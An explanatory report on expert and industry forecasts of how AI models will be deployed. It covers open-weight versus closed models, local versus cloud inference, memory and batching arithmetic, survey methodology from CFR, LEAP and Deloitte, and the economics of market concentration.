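# Expert forecasts of how AI systems will be deployed

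## Access, ownership and scale

Some AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, run in data centres, and people and organisations use them over the internet. Others are files that anyone can download and run. In published forecasts, AI researchers, foreign-policy specialists, trained forecasters and industry analysts disagree about which arrangement will prevail over the next decade, and about whether companies will offer their strongest systems to the public at all.

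Some forecasts seem to disagree only because they concern different things. A forecast may be about access (who may use a system and on what terms), ownership (who holds the model and the machines that run it), or scale (how large the model is and, largely as a consequence, where it runs). Predictions that downloadable models will become dominant and that AI will stay in the cloud can both be right, since a model can be free to download and still so large that nearly everyone rents it in the cloud.

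### What a developer keeps and what it gives away

Training leaves a developer with a very long list of numbers, the model's weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes them in its Open Source AI Definition as learned parameters that overlay a model's architecture (its fixed plan of calculations) to produce an output from an input. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference. Anyone with the weights, the code and a powerful enough computer can do this, but people without the weights have to go through someone who has them.

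The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only as a service. Programmers and businesses usually get access through an API. Their software sends text to the provider over the internet and receives an answer, and they pay by the amount of text processed. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that this arrangement lets a developer choose who gets access, watch for abuse and roll back a release that goes wrong.

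The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, gives up all of those powers. It cannot see who runs the model or for what purpose, and its fixes reach only the users who install them. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI, publishes open-weight models itself, so it has little reason to exaggerate the loss of control. Tse and colleagues also point out that a company can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot recall weights that others have already copied. The stock of downloadable models will therefore hardly shrink, whatever governments or companies decide, but it is uncertain whether future, stronger models will be released this way.

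Access can also be much narrower than in a public service. In a restricted release, only users chosen by the developer or under a government rule get the model. Some developers released models this way in 2026. Internal deployment is narrower still, because the company that built the model uses it for its own work, before or without any public release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies internally deployed systems as an area where outsiders know especially little. Their use makes deployment forecasts harder to check, because counts of downloads and API traffic don't include it.

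### Open weights are not open source

When the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, Lv (2026) repeated the company's description of it as open source in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Journalists and developers routinely use the term this way, although it is wrong by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

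Under that definition, everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. To make this possible, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot share, but they must still describe it in full. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the required description of the data.

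Some models are fully open. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) names Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the institute Ai2, which Lambert helped to build. NVIDIA's Nemotron models are partly open, since the company releases much of their training data but not all of it. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* treats openness as a spectrum because a developer can open or close the code, the weights and the data separately.

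Some open-weight models have permissive software licences that allow nearly any use, but Kimi K3's licence is more restrictive. According to Lambert's summary, a company that sells inference on K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI above a threshold of $20 million, and very large products must display the model's name. So even when a model can be downloaded, its licence may limit who can use it and how. Courts have not yet tested most of these terms.

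For deployment, a model's weights matter more than its data and training code, because a hospital or a hobbyist needs the weights to run the model and would need the rest only to reproduce it. But the exact definition of an open model can still change a forecast. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, reserves the term "open foundation model" for models with at least tens of billions of parameters and potentially dangerous abilities, which excludes a small model that anyone can download to a phone.

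### Phones, server rooms and rented clouds

A local model runs on hardware its user controls, such as a phone, a laptop or a company's own server. A model that an organisation runs in its own data centre or server room is usually called on-premises. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a German guide for small and medium-sized firms, recommends local models to companies that want to keep control of their data. It also warns that a firm hosting a language model on its own servers for its employees will generally count as a "provider" under the EU's AI Act, not just a user of someone else's product, and so take on legal duties.

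There are many exceptions to the common assumption that open models run locally and closed models run in the cloud. Moonshot AI gives away the weights of Kimi K3 and also sells API access to it. The model's licence has a clause about inference businesses, which would make no sense unless the company expected others to sell access too. Customers of those businesses use an open-weight model without owning a copy of it or the hardware it runs on.

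Some closed models run on users' own devices. Google (2026) reported on its Android developers' blog that Gemini Nano, the model it supplies with Android, had become available on over 140 million devices. In June 2026 Apple described two models of its own that run on its devices, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion. These models are slightly unusual for closed models because a copy of the weights leaves the company. The copy arrives as a component of the operating system, so the phone's owner can use its features while the company chooses the model and decides when to replace it. Google is building the next Gemini Nano on Gemma 4, a model whose weights it publishes under a permissive licence, so an open model and a closed product built on it may soon run on the same phone.

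The company that controls a model can be different from the one that owns the data centers it runs in. Apple's strongest model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on NVIDIA processors in Google's cloud, under privacy guarantees that Apple extends to those machines. Forecasters who predict "concentration" ought to specify whether they mean control of models or ownership of data centers, since there could be many model makers but only three cloud companies.

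### How much memory a model needs

Whether a model can run at home is, to begin with, a matter of arithmetic. The machine has to hold the weights, and their size follows from how many there are and how precisely it stores each one:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The number of bytes needed to store a model is its number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight because a byte has eight bits. Developers commonly use 16 bits per weight. At 16 bits, a model with 27 billion weights needs 54 gigabytes (GB), too much for a gaming graphics card with 32 GB of memory. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes the model smaller but somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits, the same model needs 27 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 billion bytes, or 13.5 GB, which leaves 18.5 GB on the card for the text the model is working on.

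Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists its weights as 4-bit. That comes to 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes (TB). Holding the weights alone would take 44 of those gaming cards. The true size is a little larger, because the format also stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
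|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion (Apple's smaller device model) | 6 GB | 3 GB | 1.5 GB |
| 20 billion (Apple's larger device model) | 40 GB | 20 GB | 10 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |

Further quantization would not easily shrink K3. Moonshot AI already trained the model to work with 4-bit weights, so the 1.4 TB figure already includes the usual saving.

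K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its weights are in blocks called experts, and the model selects 16 of its 896 experts for each token (a word or a piece of one). The model card also lists 104 billion active parameters, the ones used in any one step, which take up 52 GB at 4 bits each. The machine needs more memory than that because the next token may need different experts, so all 896 have to be quickly accessible. Memory needs therefore depend on the total number of parameters, while the number of active parameters determines how much calculation each token requires.

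Apple found a partial way around this for its 20-billion-parameter model. The whole model is stored in flash, the slower memory where a device keeps photos and apps. Flash is too slow to swap experts at every token, so the model selects a set when it first reads the request and changes it only occasionally. Between 1 and 4 billion parameters are active at a time. At 4 bits per parameter, these would take up 0.5 to 2 GB of working memory instead of 10 GB. This method would not make it possible to run K3 at home, because its active parameters alone exceed the memory of a 32 GB card.

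Anyone can download K3, but few have the hardware to run it. Dell's page for the model lists only one compatible Dell machine, a server with NVIDIA's B300 data-centre processors. A bank could buy one and run K3 on-premises, while a household would rent access to one. Other open-weight developers deliberately release models that run on less powerful hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, which appeared in February 2026 with smaller models and ready-made quantized versions for local use, as a sign that open weights are no longer useful only to people with powerful computers. Calculating whether a model fits on a machine doesn't show how well it performs, which has to be tested.

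### Whose forecasts, and forecasts of what

Studies relevant to AI access, ownership and scale use "expert" for quite different groups of people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defined experts as people who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Publishing there is good evidence that someone understands how models learn, but weaker evidence that they know how much a hospital will pay to keep its data on site.

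The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed its own members and partner institutes abroad. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal) reports 362 responses from spring 2026, of which 237 covered every section. Of those who gave personal details, 84 percent worked from North America and 41 percent were 65 or older. More respondents rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations (73 percent) than with technical developments in AI (39 percent).

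The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is broader. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists and 60 superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments on world affairs. The panel answers questions every month, so researchers can track how the same people's views change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this as an attempt to reduce some known weaknesses of expert surveys, including selection bias and the effects of question framing.

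Industry analysts are a less clearly defined group, and most have a stake in the outcome. Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, builds open models and argues for them in public. Such involvement is a reason to read these analysts' forecasts with some care, but it also explains why the forecasts are so specific.

These groups also forecast different things, and the largest difference is between forecasts about building AI and forecasts about using it. The questionnaire for CFR's survey, *AI and the Next Global Order*, included a slider for the year 2035. It ran from two or three actors "capable of building frontier systems" (the most capable models at a given date) to dozens of actors able to develop such systems independently. The slider covers only builders, so a response at the concentrated end doesn't show whether the respondent expects everyone else to rent those few actors'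 models, download them or go without. If one of three builders published its weights, thousands of firms could own a frontier model, but the scale would still record that world as highly concentrated.

The same distinction applies to governments. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that a country that runs a foreign model cheaply, through an API or on its own machines, does not thereby gain the capacity to train such a model or adapt it to its own institutions. The argument is weaker for adaptation when the weights are open, because whoever holds them can train the model further, and Tse and colleagues count work on neglected languages among the benefits. The argument does hold for building a model from scratch. Prices have fallen most steeply for inference, not training, so cheaper AI spreads use faster than it increases the number of builders.

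*Introducing LEAP* includes forecasts of use, such as the share of American working hours in which people will have help from generative AI in 2030. Such a forecast doesn't specify who will own the systems or how large they will be, since the help could come from a laptop or a data centre. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) separates these questions more carefully than most forecasts, with distinct expectations for how far open models trail closed ones, who will build them and who will adopt them. It says that many people, companies and governments want open models, but that continued supply depends on finding a business model that funds giving the weights away.

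## What surveys of experts find

The three surveys closest to this subject cover it only indirectly. CFR asked who will be able to build frontier systems in 2035. The LEAP panel forecast how far open-weight models will trail closed ones on a set of tests. Deloitte, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, asked executives what kinds of model and hardware their firms use now and expect to use by 2028. None of them asked how much of the world's AI use will run in a few companies' data centres and how much on people's own machines.

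### Who will be able to build frontier AI

Brandt and Segal recruited CFR's members and partner institutes by email and collected answers from 30 April to 16 June 2026. Among those who gave their profession, 28 percent worked mainly in international relations or security studies and 17 percent in AI or computer science research. One in ten worked for an AI lab or an infrastructure company.

Respondents gave their estimate for 2035 on a slider from 0 to 100, then rated their confidence in it. Concentration is expected by 46 percent and diffusion by 54 percent. Only 10 percent chose a score between 40 and 60, and the rest cluster towards the two ends. The average answer would therefore describe an outcome that few respondents expect.

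Brandt and Segal describe the 46 percent as foreseeing two or three builders and the 54 percent as foreseeing dozens. This is probably too strong, because those phrases label the ends of the slider and the split seems to fall at the midpoint. Someone who chose 35 or 65 may have had five or ten builders in mind. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest that the sample divides because one camp expects progress to keep requiring bigger and more expensive models, while the other expects breakthroughs that make frontier models small and cheap.

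The direction of the scale is also inconsistent. In the note on coding, 0 means "highly concentrated" and 100 means "widely distributed", but the breakdown by age counts scores above 50 as expecting concentration. The most likely explanation is that Brandt and Segal reversed the scores before analysing them. They appear to have done the same with a second slider, on international governance. In the questionnaire, 0 means fully coherent governance, but in the results, low scores (the mean is 32) count as forecasts of fragmentation. Without a reversal, more than 80 percent of respondents would expect the major countries to follow common, enforced rules by 2035. That is hard to believe, since only 5 percent of the sample think domestic institutions are keeping pace with AI.

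The age figures also agree with the headline result. Of the 65 respondents aged 35 to 49, 61 percent expect concentration, as do 53 percent of the 64 aged 50 to 64 and 32 percent of the 95 aged 65 or over. The average weighted by group size is 46 percent. If the reversal was a mistake, the overall split would change little because the two sides are nearly equal, but older respondents would be more likely than younger ones to expect concentration.

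If the published direction is correct, the narrow majority expecting diffusion depends on the oldest group. Among the other respondents in the age breakdown, 57 percent expect concentration. A survey sent to a younger mailing list could therefore have found a majority expecting concentration.

CFR also listed seven events and asked respondents how each would change their estimates if it happened within three years. More than 60 percent said that a government takeover of a leading lab would concentrate capabilities, and as many said so of a serious accident. Fifty-three percent said the same of a conflict between the US and China, and 43 percent said it of a binding international treaty, perhaps because they had nuclear arms control in mind. More than 65 percent expected capabilities to spread if a coalition of Global South states pooled its computing power, or if a major open-source release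 matched frontier models. Just over half thought that mass protests against AI would make little difference.

The answer about open-source releases is odd because the slider measures who can build frontier models, not who can run them. Some respondents may think access to a strong model helps people learn to build their own. Others probably read "capabilities" as the ability to use frontier AI. Brandt and Segal suggest that different ideas of diffusion may explain part of the split. The survey closed about six weeks before Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, so the answers don't reflect that release.

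The CFR questionnaire has no answer option about small models or models that run on or near the user's device, though one reported result sounds like a forecast about deploying them. Brandt and Segal report that 64 percent think the Global South will benefit meaningfully only if AI development shifts away from models that need enormous amounts of data, energy and computing power. In the full results, they describe the alternative as smaller "edge" models. The closest answer option is that AI becomes a general-purpose technology "accessible at low cost", which would fit a cheap API served from a data centre as well as a model on a phone.

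The answers on economic gains bear more directly on ownership. By Brandt and Segal's count, 68 percent of respondents expect AI's productivity gains to go mainly to advanced economies or a small number of private actors, compared with 46 percent who expect few developers. Many respondents therefore expect dozens of developers but also expect the gains to be concentrated, unless the people who finished the questionnaire differ greatly from those who stopped early.

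### How far open models will trail closed ones

LEAP comes closer to addressing the question of open and closed models. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports its first three monthly surveys, with answers from 339 experts as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The researchers invited the experts from lists they had drawn up for each field. For each question, panellists see background information and, where one exists, a figure for the current level. They explain their forecasts in writing, and part of their pay depends on their accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

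In the third survey, respondents forecast the "mean benchmark performance" of the best closed-weight and the best open-weight models at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. This score is the average of four results. Two come from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (one result for its first three tiers and one for the hardest tier). The other two come from SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering, and ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning. The best model can differ from test to test.

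Murphy and colleagues gave panellists a September 2025 baseline, averaged across tests, of 30.0 percent for closed models and 17.2 percent for open ones. The gap varied widely by test. In software engineering the open model was only about 5 points behind (65.4 against 70.8 percent), while on the easier FrontierMath tiers it scored 2.1 percent against the closed model's 24.8 percent.

The median forecasts were as follows, in percent. The gaps are simple differences between the medians.

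| End of | Experts: closed | Experts: open | Gap | Public: closed | Public: open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 35 | 20 | 15 | 31 | 20 | 11 |
| 2027 | 50 | 37 | 13 | 40 | 31 | 9 |
| 2030 | 70 | 53 | 17 | 48 | 40 | 8 |

Experts expect the gap to stay at about 15 points, and superforecasters gave similar answers. The public expects a smaller gap that narrows slightly, so it seems more optimistic about open models.

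The experts forecast a roughly stable gap in scores between closed and open models, but their answers imply a growing delay before open models match closed models' scores. They expect closed models to score 35 at the end of 2025, and open models to rise from 20 then to 37 two years later. On a straight line between those dates, open models reach 35 after about 21 months. By the same method, they reach the closed models' 2027 score of 50 about 29 months after closed models do. The public's medians imply lags of 24 and 36 months. The public's gap is smaller in points only because the public expects all models to improve slowly, and at that pace open models take a long time to make up 8 points. These are rough calculations from medians, and few panellists may have worked out the lags that their answers imply.

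Panellists who expected a wide gap between closed and open developers mostly pointed to the money that closed developers can spend on computing power, data and staff, or to the chance that one of them finds a better architecture and keeps it secret. Those who expected a narrow gap thought open developers would copy expensive techniques soon after their invention. The two groups also extrapolated from different past data. One forecaster put past lags at between 6 and 22 months, while another cited a popular leaderboard on which the gap had shrunk from 8 percent to under 2 percent in a year.

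Many who forecast a narrow gap had a more technical reason. They expected both kinds of model to approach full marks before 2030. The gap in scores would then close even if open models were still just as many months behind, because the tests could no longer measure the difference. This now looks more plausible, since the panel has underestimated how quickly scores rise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey in which the median expert expected the best model to solve 33 percent of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. The gaps forecast in the table may prove more accurate than the scores, but if both kinds of model approach full marks early, even an accurate forecast of the 2030 gap will be of little use for comparing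 open and closed models.

It would also be weak evidence about deployment. The best open model on these tests may be far too large to run outside a data centre, as Kimi K3 is, and a company may be happy with a model that scores well below the top if it is cheap or lets the company keep patient records on site.

### A share of votes is not a probability

The first LEAP survey gave panellists three scenarios for AI in 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI competes with and can surpass the best human minds. Murphy and colleagues asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23 percent for rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first announced this as a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario, although panellists had not been asked how likely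 each scenario was.

Those are different quantities. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10 percent chance. If it happens, 95 percent of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, 15 percent will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share of votes is then

0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15% = 9.5% + 13.5% = 23%

A second expert might be certain that progress will be moderate and that 23 percent of the panel will still call it rapid. This expert would also write 23, despite giving rapid progress no chance. Readers therefore can't infer an expert's probability from the answer without knowing how that expert assumed the panel would vote.

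Readers pointed this out, and the institute reworded the result. In the new wording, recorded in a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert thinks that 23 percent of panellists will say the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This wording is accurate but less useful, and some panellists may have misread the question the same way the institute's staff did.

The roundabout wording makes the forecasts easier to score. LEAP pays for accuracy, and in 2030 the institute will be able to count votes, whereas people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. Anyone who writes a forecasting question about deployment faces the same choice. People want to know whether AI will be mostly local by 2030, but a phone that handles easy requests itself and passes hard ones to a data centre could count either way. A question that can be scored has to be about something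 definite, such as devices sold or text processed, so it may not capture what people want to know.

Smaller changes in wording can also change answers a lot. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey that asked researchers when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half of them estimated the probability for given years, and the other half estimated the year for given probabilities. The first group's answers implied a 50 percent chance within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. When the survey asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the date for a 50 percent chance moved from 2047 to 2116.

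### What companies plan to run

In November and December 2025, Deloitte surveyed 515 American leaders who make decisions about AI purchases, rather than a panel of forecasters. All were at director level or above in companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. They came from five sectors: consumer goods, energy and industry, finance, health care, and technology, media and telecommunications.

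Deloitte's survey divided models into four types: closed models, open models, AI built into software that the company rents, and "derivative" models, which are fine-tuned or customised. Closed models were the most used, but they accounted for only about a third of the answers. In technology, media and telecommunications, where their use was slightly above average, the figure was 34 percent. For 2028, the survey found "no clear direction" on which type or mix would prevail.

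That result is hard to interpret because the four types overlap. An assistant built into rented office software often runs on a closed model, and a derivative model may start from open weights or from a closed developer's fine-tuning service. A company that moved from closed models to packaged software might still depend on the same developer. The consultants also say, based on their experience with clients rather than the survey, that closed models account for 60 to 70 percent of usage among market leaders. The overlap could explain some of the difference between this figure and the survey's, which is about half as large.

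Respondents agreed much more about hardware. Deloitte asked about "AI factories", meaning computing installations that a company builds on its own premises specifically for AI. At the time of the survey, 64 percent had started at least a limited deployment, and 88 percent expected to have done so by 2028. Respondents also expected the share with AI running at scale "at the edge", near where the data originates, to double from 36 to 72 percent.

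If those plans came true, most large American companies would run some AI on their own hardware within about two years, but this could be a very small part of their AI use. A company that owns an AI factory can also rent more computing from the cloud, and the respondents expect their total use to grow quickly. Thirty percent used more than 10 billion tokens a month, and 61 percent expected to by 2028. Local computing could therefore grow fast and still handle a shrinking share of the work. The most common edge deployment, which 68 percent reported, also depends partly on the cloud, because a cloud service manages the local hardware.

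Deloitte has a commercial interest in these findings. One of the named authors leads its hybrid cloud infrastructure business and another leads its AI and engineering business, and the article concludes that companies will need a hybrid of cloud and private infrastructure and careful planning to run it. This doesn't make the percentages wrong, but the respondents were very optimistic about their own plans. About half said that economic uncertainty might limit their investment, yet 97 percent were confident that they could scale up their AI work in three years. It seems best to treat the 2028 figures as ambitions.

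### What AI researchers were not asked

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, does not forecast how AI will be deployed. It counts a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could accomplish it within a year if it chose to. For the broader milestones, it told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". A system that its developer never released could meet either definition, so the survey's well-known dates don't indicate who will have access to such systems.

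In the late-2025 LEAP survey, the median expert expected the world's hyperscale data centres, those of at least 100 megawatts, to reach 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Superforecasters expected 86 gigawatts and the public 83, so all three groups expected capacity to more than double. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the experts' figure falls within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108 gigawatts. These forecasts don't show what share of AI computing will happen in hyperscale data centres, because those centres also do a lot of computing unrelated to AI, and the question leaves out computing on phones, laptops and company servers.

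One survey also includes commercial release in its definition of artificial general intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers this survey, which asked panellists in April and May 2026 when most of them will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, put it at 2050. To count, a system must outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and be commercially available. The answers therefore combine a forecast of ability with a forecast of release. An expert who expected such a system in 2035, but thought its developer would keep it for internal use until 2045, ought to have answered 2045. The institute's summary of the survey includes no question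 that separates the two forecasts, and none about open and closed models or where AI will run.

### Who answers, and what their answers are worth

All of these samples consist of people who agreed to take part, and the groups that agreed least often may be the best informed. Of the 1,640 people from industry on Murphy and colleagues' expanded lists, 57 (about 3.5 percent) completed at least one survey, compared with 96 of 881 policy specialists (about 11 percent). The Forecasting Research Institute counted only 20 people from five leading AI companies in the whole panel. Staff at such companies are the most likely to know of unreleased systems and of plans to withhold or publish weights, but also to have signed agreements not to talk about them.

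Murphy and colleagues correct for uneven participation by giving more weight to under-represented groups, so that the sample resembles their original lists. They report that this doesn't change their main conclusions. However, weighting can only correct for characteristics they can observe, so it wouldn't help if, for example, people with strong feelings about open models were more willing to take a 45-minute survey. Even an observable characteristic such as age can matter a lot when a majority is small. In CFR's results, leaving out one age group reverses the majority.

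Experts' forecasts seem to differ little by profession. The Forecasting Research Institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists across the first three LEAP surveys, and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, little more than chance would produce. Most of the disagreement is within professions. On the questions that let panellists give a range, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51 percent of the total variation to differences between forecasters and 49 percent to each forecaster's own uncertainty. CFR's slider recorded a single point per person, and respondents rated their confidence separately, so the two clusters in its results probably make respondents look more certain than they were.

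Surveys show this kind of spread well, and LEAP's written reasons are arguably more useful than its medians, because a reader can check whether a reason still holds. Surveys are much weaker evidence about which camp is right. Expertise in a subject does not guarantee better forecasts about it. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters did equally well overall on 38 questions with known answers. A survey whose target date has passed, such as Pew's 2010 survey on cloud computing, can be compared with what happened. CFR's answers can't be checked this way until 2035, and someone will then have to decide which developers count as independent.

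## The economic arguments for central and local AI

Much of the disagreement in the surveys is about economics. People who expect AI to stay in a few companies' data centres point to the cost of training, the efficiency of shared machines and customers' willingness to pay for the best model. People who expect it to spread to open models and users' own hardware think that a cheap model will soon be good enough for most work, and that many organisations have reasons besides price to run their own.

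### Training is expensive and copies are cheap

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra have given the fullest account of why the market might concentrate. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide a developer's costs into training the model, adapting it to particular uses and running it. Training costs a great deal and happens once per model, adaptation is much cheaper, and running costs little per answer. The average cost therefore falls as sales rise:

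average cost = training cost ÷ amount sold + running cost

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training and $1 on running the model for every million tokens. If it sells 100 trillion tokens, training adds $10 to the cost of each million, for a total of $11. With ten times the sales, training adds only $1 and the total is $2. At a price of $5 per million tokens, the larger seller makes $3 per million, while a newcomer with an equally good model but a tenth of the sales loses money. The same model can also check code, plan holidays and give health advice, so a developer can spread its training cost over many industries.

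These costs limit how many developers a market can support. If developers together earn $60 billion a year after running costs, and each must spend $6 billion a year to stay at the frontier, at most ten can break even. If that cost triples while their combined earnings double, at most six can. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier models has roughly tripled each year, but they think it is unclear whether investment needs or expected profits will grow faster.

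They compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, when many companies accepted losses for years in the hope of being among the few survivors. Network effects helped keep the number of survivors small, but they are much weaker in AI, since a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join. However, AI has a feedback loop that the platforms lacked. A lab with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, and if this effect is strong enough, the leader will keep pulling further ahead.

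The market has not moved steadily in this direction. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, described a tendency towards natural monopoly (a market that one firm can serve most cheaply) at the frontier and intense competition behind it. Fourteen months later, 16 labs had overtaken the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, and many observers thought that the leading labs' prices barely covered running costs. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The theory is hard to test because it allows for a period of costly competition before most firms drop out, so both fierce competition and monopoly are consistent with it.

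Training costs help explain why few companies build frontier models, but they don't determine where models run. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither a cloud company nor a laptop owner has to pay for the training. The case for running models in data centres depends more on how chips work than on training costs.

### Why shared machines cost less per answer

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives the calculation for the H100, a common NVIDIA data-centre chip. The H100 has 80 GB of memory and reads about 3.3 terabytes per second, so reading all of it takes about 24 milliseconds. A model that filled the memory could therefore produce at most 42 tokens per second for a single user.

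Once the chip has fetched the weights, it can apply them to many users' tokens almost as quickly as to one. Goedecke explains in *Why DeepSeek is cheap at scale but expensive to run locally* that servers therefore collect requests for a few milliseconds, typically 5 to 10 for a chatbot. The server then stacks one token from each request into a block and multiplies the whole block by the weights. If 100 users share each pass, the chip produces 100 tokens in roughly the time it takes to produce one, provided enough memory is left for all their conversations. A single conversation can't fill a block by itself because each new token depends on the one before.

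Mixture-of-experts models need especially large batches. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so on average each expert handles one token in 56. To give each expert 100 tokens per pass, a server needs a batch of 5,600 tokens, from nearly as many conversations. Someone who could afford the hardware for K3 would still use it very inefficiently if they were its only user.

People who run models on their own have partial remedies. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them in a single pass, which Epoch AI says can double the speed at no extra cost. A programmer who runs dozens of agents at once can also fill small batches at home.

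Data centres also keep their chips busy for more of the day. A chip costs about the same per hour whether or not anyone is using it, so

cost per million tokens = hourly cost ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of the chip's capacity in use. Take a machine that costs $3 an hour and can produce 10 million tokens an hour at full load:

| Who runs the machine | Utilisation | Cost per million tokens |
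|---|---|---|
| A cloud provider with customers in many time zones | 60% | $0.50 |
| A firm whose staff use it in office hours | 25% | $1.20 |
| A person who uses it for about an hour a day | 4% | $7.50 |

The individual pays 15 times as much as the cloud provider for the same model on the same machine. These rates are invented, but real differences can be larger. Patil's *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive* describes about a hundred benchmark runs by an engineer at the American insurer GEICO. The full paper, *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), finds that at one request per second, the real cost was 17.5 to 36.3 times the cost calculated for a fully used chip. One request per second is 86,400 a day, so even a popular office tool could leave the machine nearly idle. At 25 requests per second, every model that ran on a single H100 came within 20 percent of its lowest possible cost.

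Patil doesn't conclude that firms should avoid their own hardware. Its fixed cost is worth paying for steady, heavy workloads, while an API suits light or irregular ones.

The calculation also attributes the whole cost of the machine to AI. Someone who already owns a phone or gaming PC that sits idle pays little more than the electricity to run a model on it, which is a reason to run AI locally as long as the model fits. Batching and utilisation don't favour closed models over open ones, because a cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can fill its chips in the same way.

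### What closed labs gain from their own products

Closed labs can see how customers use their models, while developers of open-weight models mostly cannot. In the mid-2026 bets published on Interconnects, Lambert argues that this difference now matters more because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. When programmers use Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, the labs can collect the models' attempts at real work and users' reactions to them. Lambert calls this the first clear technical area in which closed labs can dominate.

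Korinek and Vipra gave less weight to such data in 2024, when they judged that it was not the main source of improvement in models. They cite work by Gans showing that lagging firms can benefit more from data than leading firms if its returns diminish quickly enough. Coding agents were not yet a large business then, so Lambert's judgement rests on more relevant experience. But Lambert says only that labs could potentially train on user feedback in this way, and does not estimate how much it helps.

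The labs also need customers to pay more for a better model. Interconnects' *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* (2026) describes coding agents as the first area where a huge market will keep paying for improvements. Lambert would pay $2,000 a month for the current tools. That price can be reasonable, because an employer whose programmer costs $15,000 a month would lose money by switching to a free tool if the switch made the programmer more than about 13 percent less productive.

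In the same essay, from June 2026, Lambert forecasts that the labs will release their best models in their own products first and through APIs later. Lambert expects computing power to be scarce enough that labs will save it for the uses with the highest margins. Labs will also want to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Lambert thinks these effects will become clear over five to ten years, and that investors' subsidies and a rush to build data centres will shape prices until then.

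If this is right, a company that builds its own software on an API will use an older model than a subscriber to the lab's coding agent. Open-weight models would have weaker competition in the API market, but their developers would wait longer for outputs to distil. The forecast would be hard to score because it doesn't specify how long the delay must be or how many labs must impose one.

### When a free model is good enough

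The economic case for open models starts with competition between hosts. A closed lab sets the price of its own model. Once an open-weight model can do the same task, any cloud company can download it and sell access without having training costs to recover. A host that charges much more than its running costs will lose customers to a cheaper one. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, calls the resulting price cuts incredible, provided the model has a permissive licence. Kimi K3's licence isn't fully permissive, and larger hosts may have to pass on to customers whatever they pay Moonshot AI.

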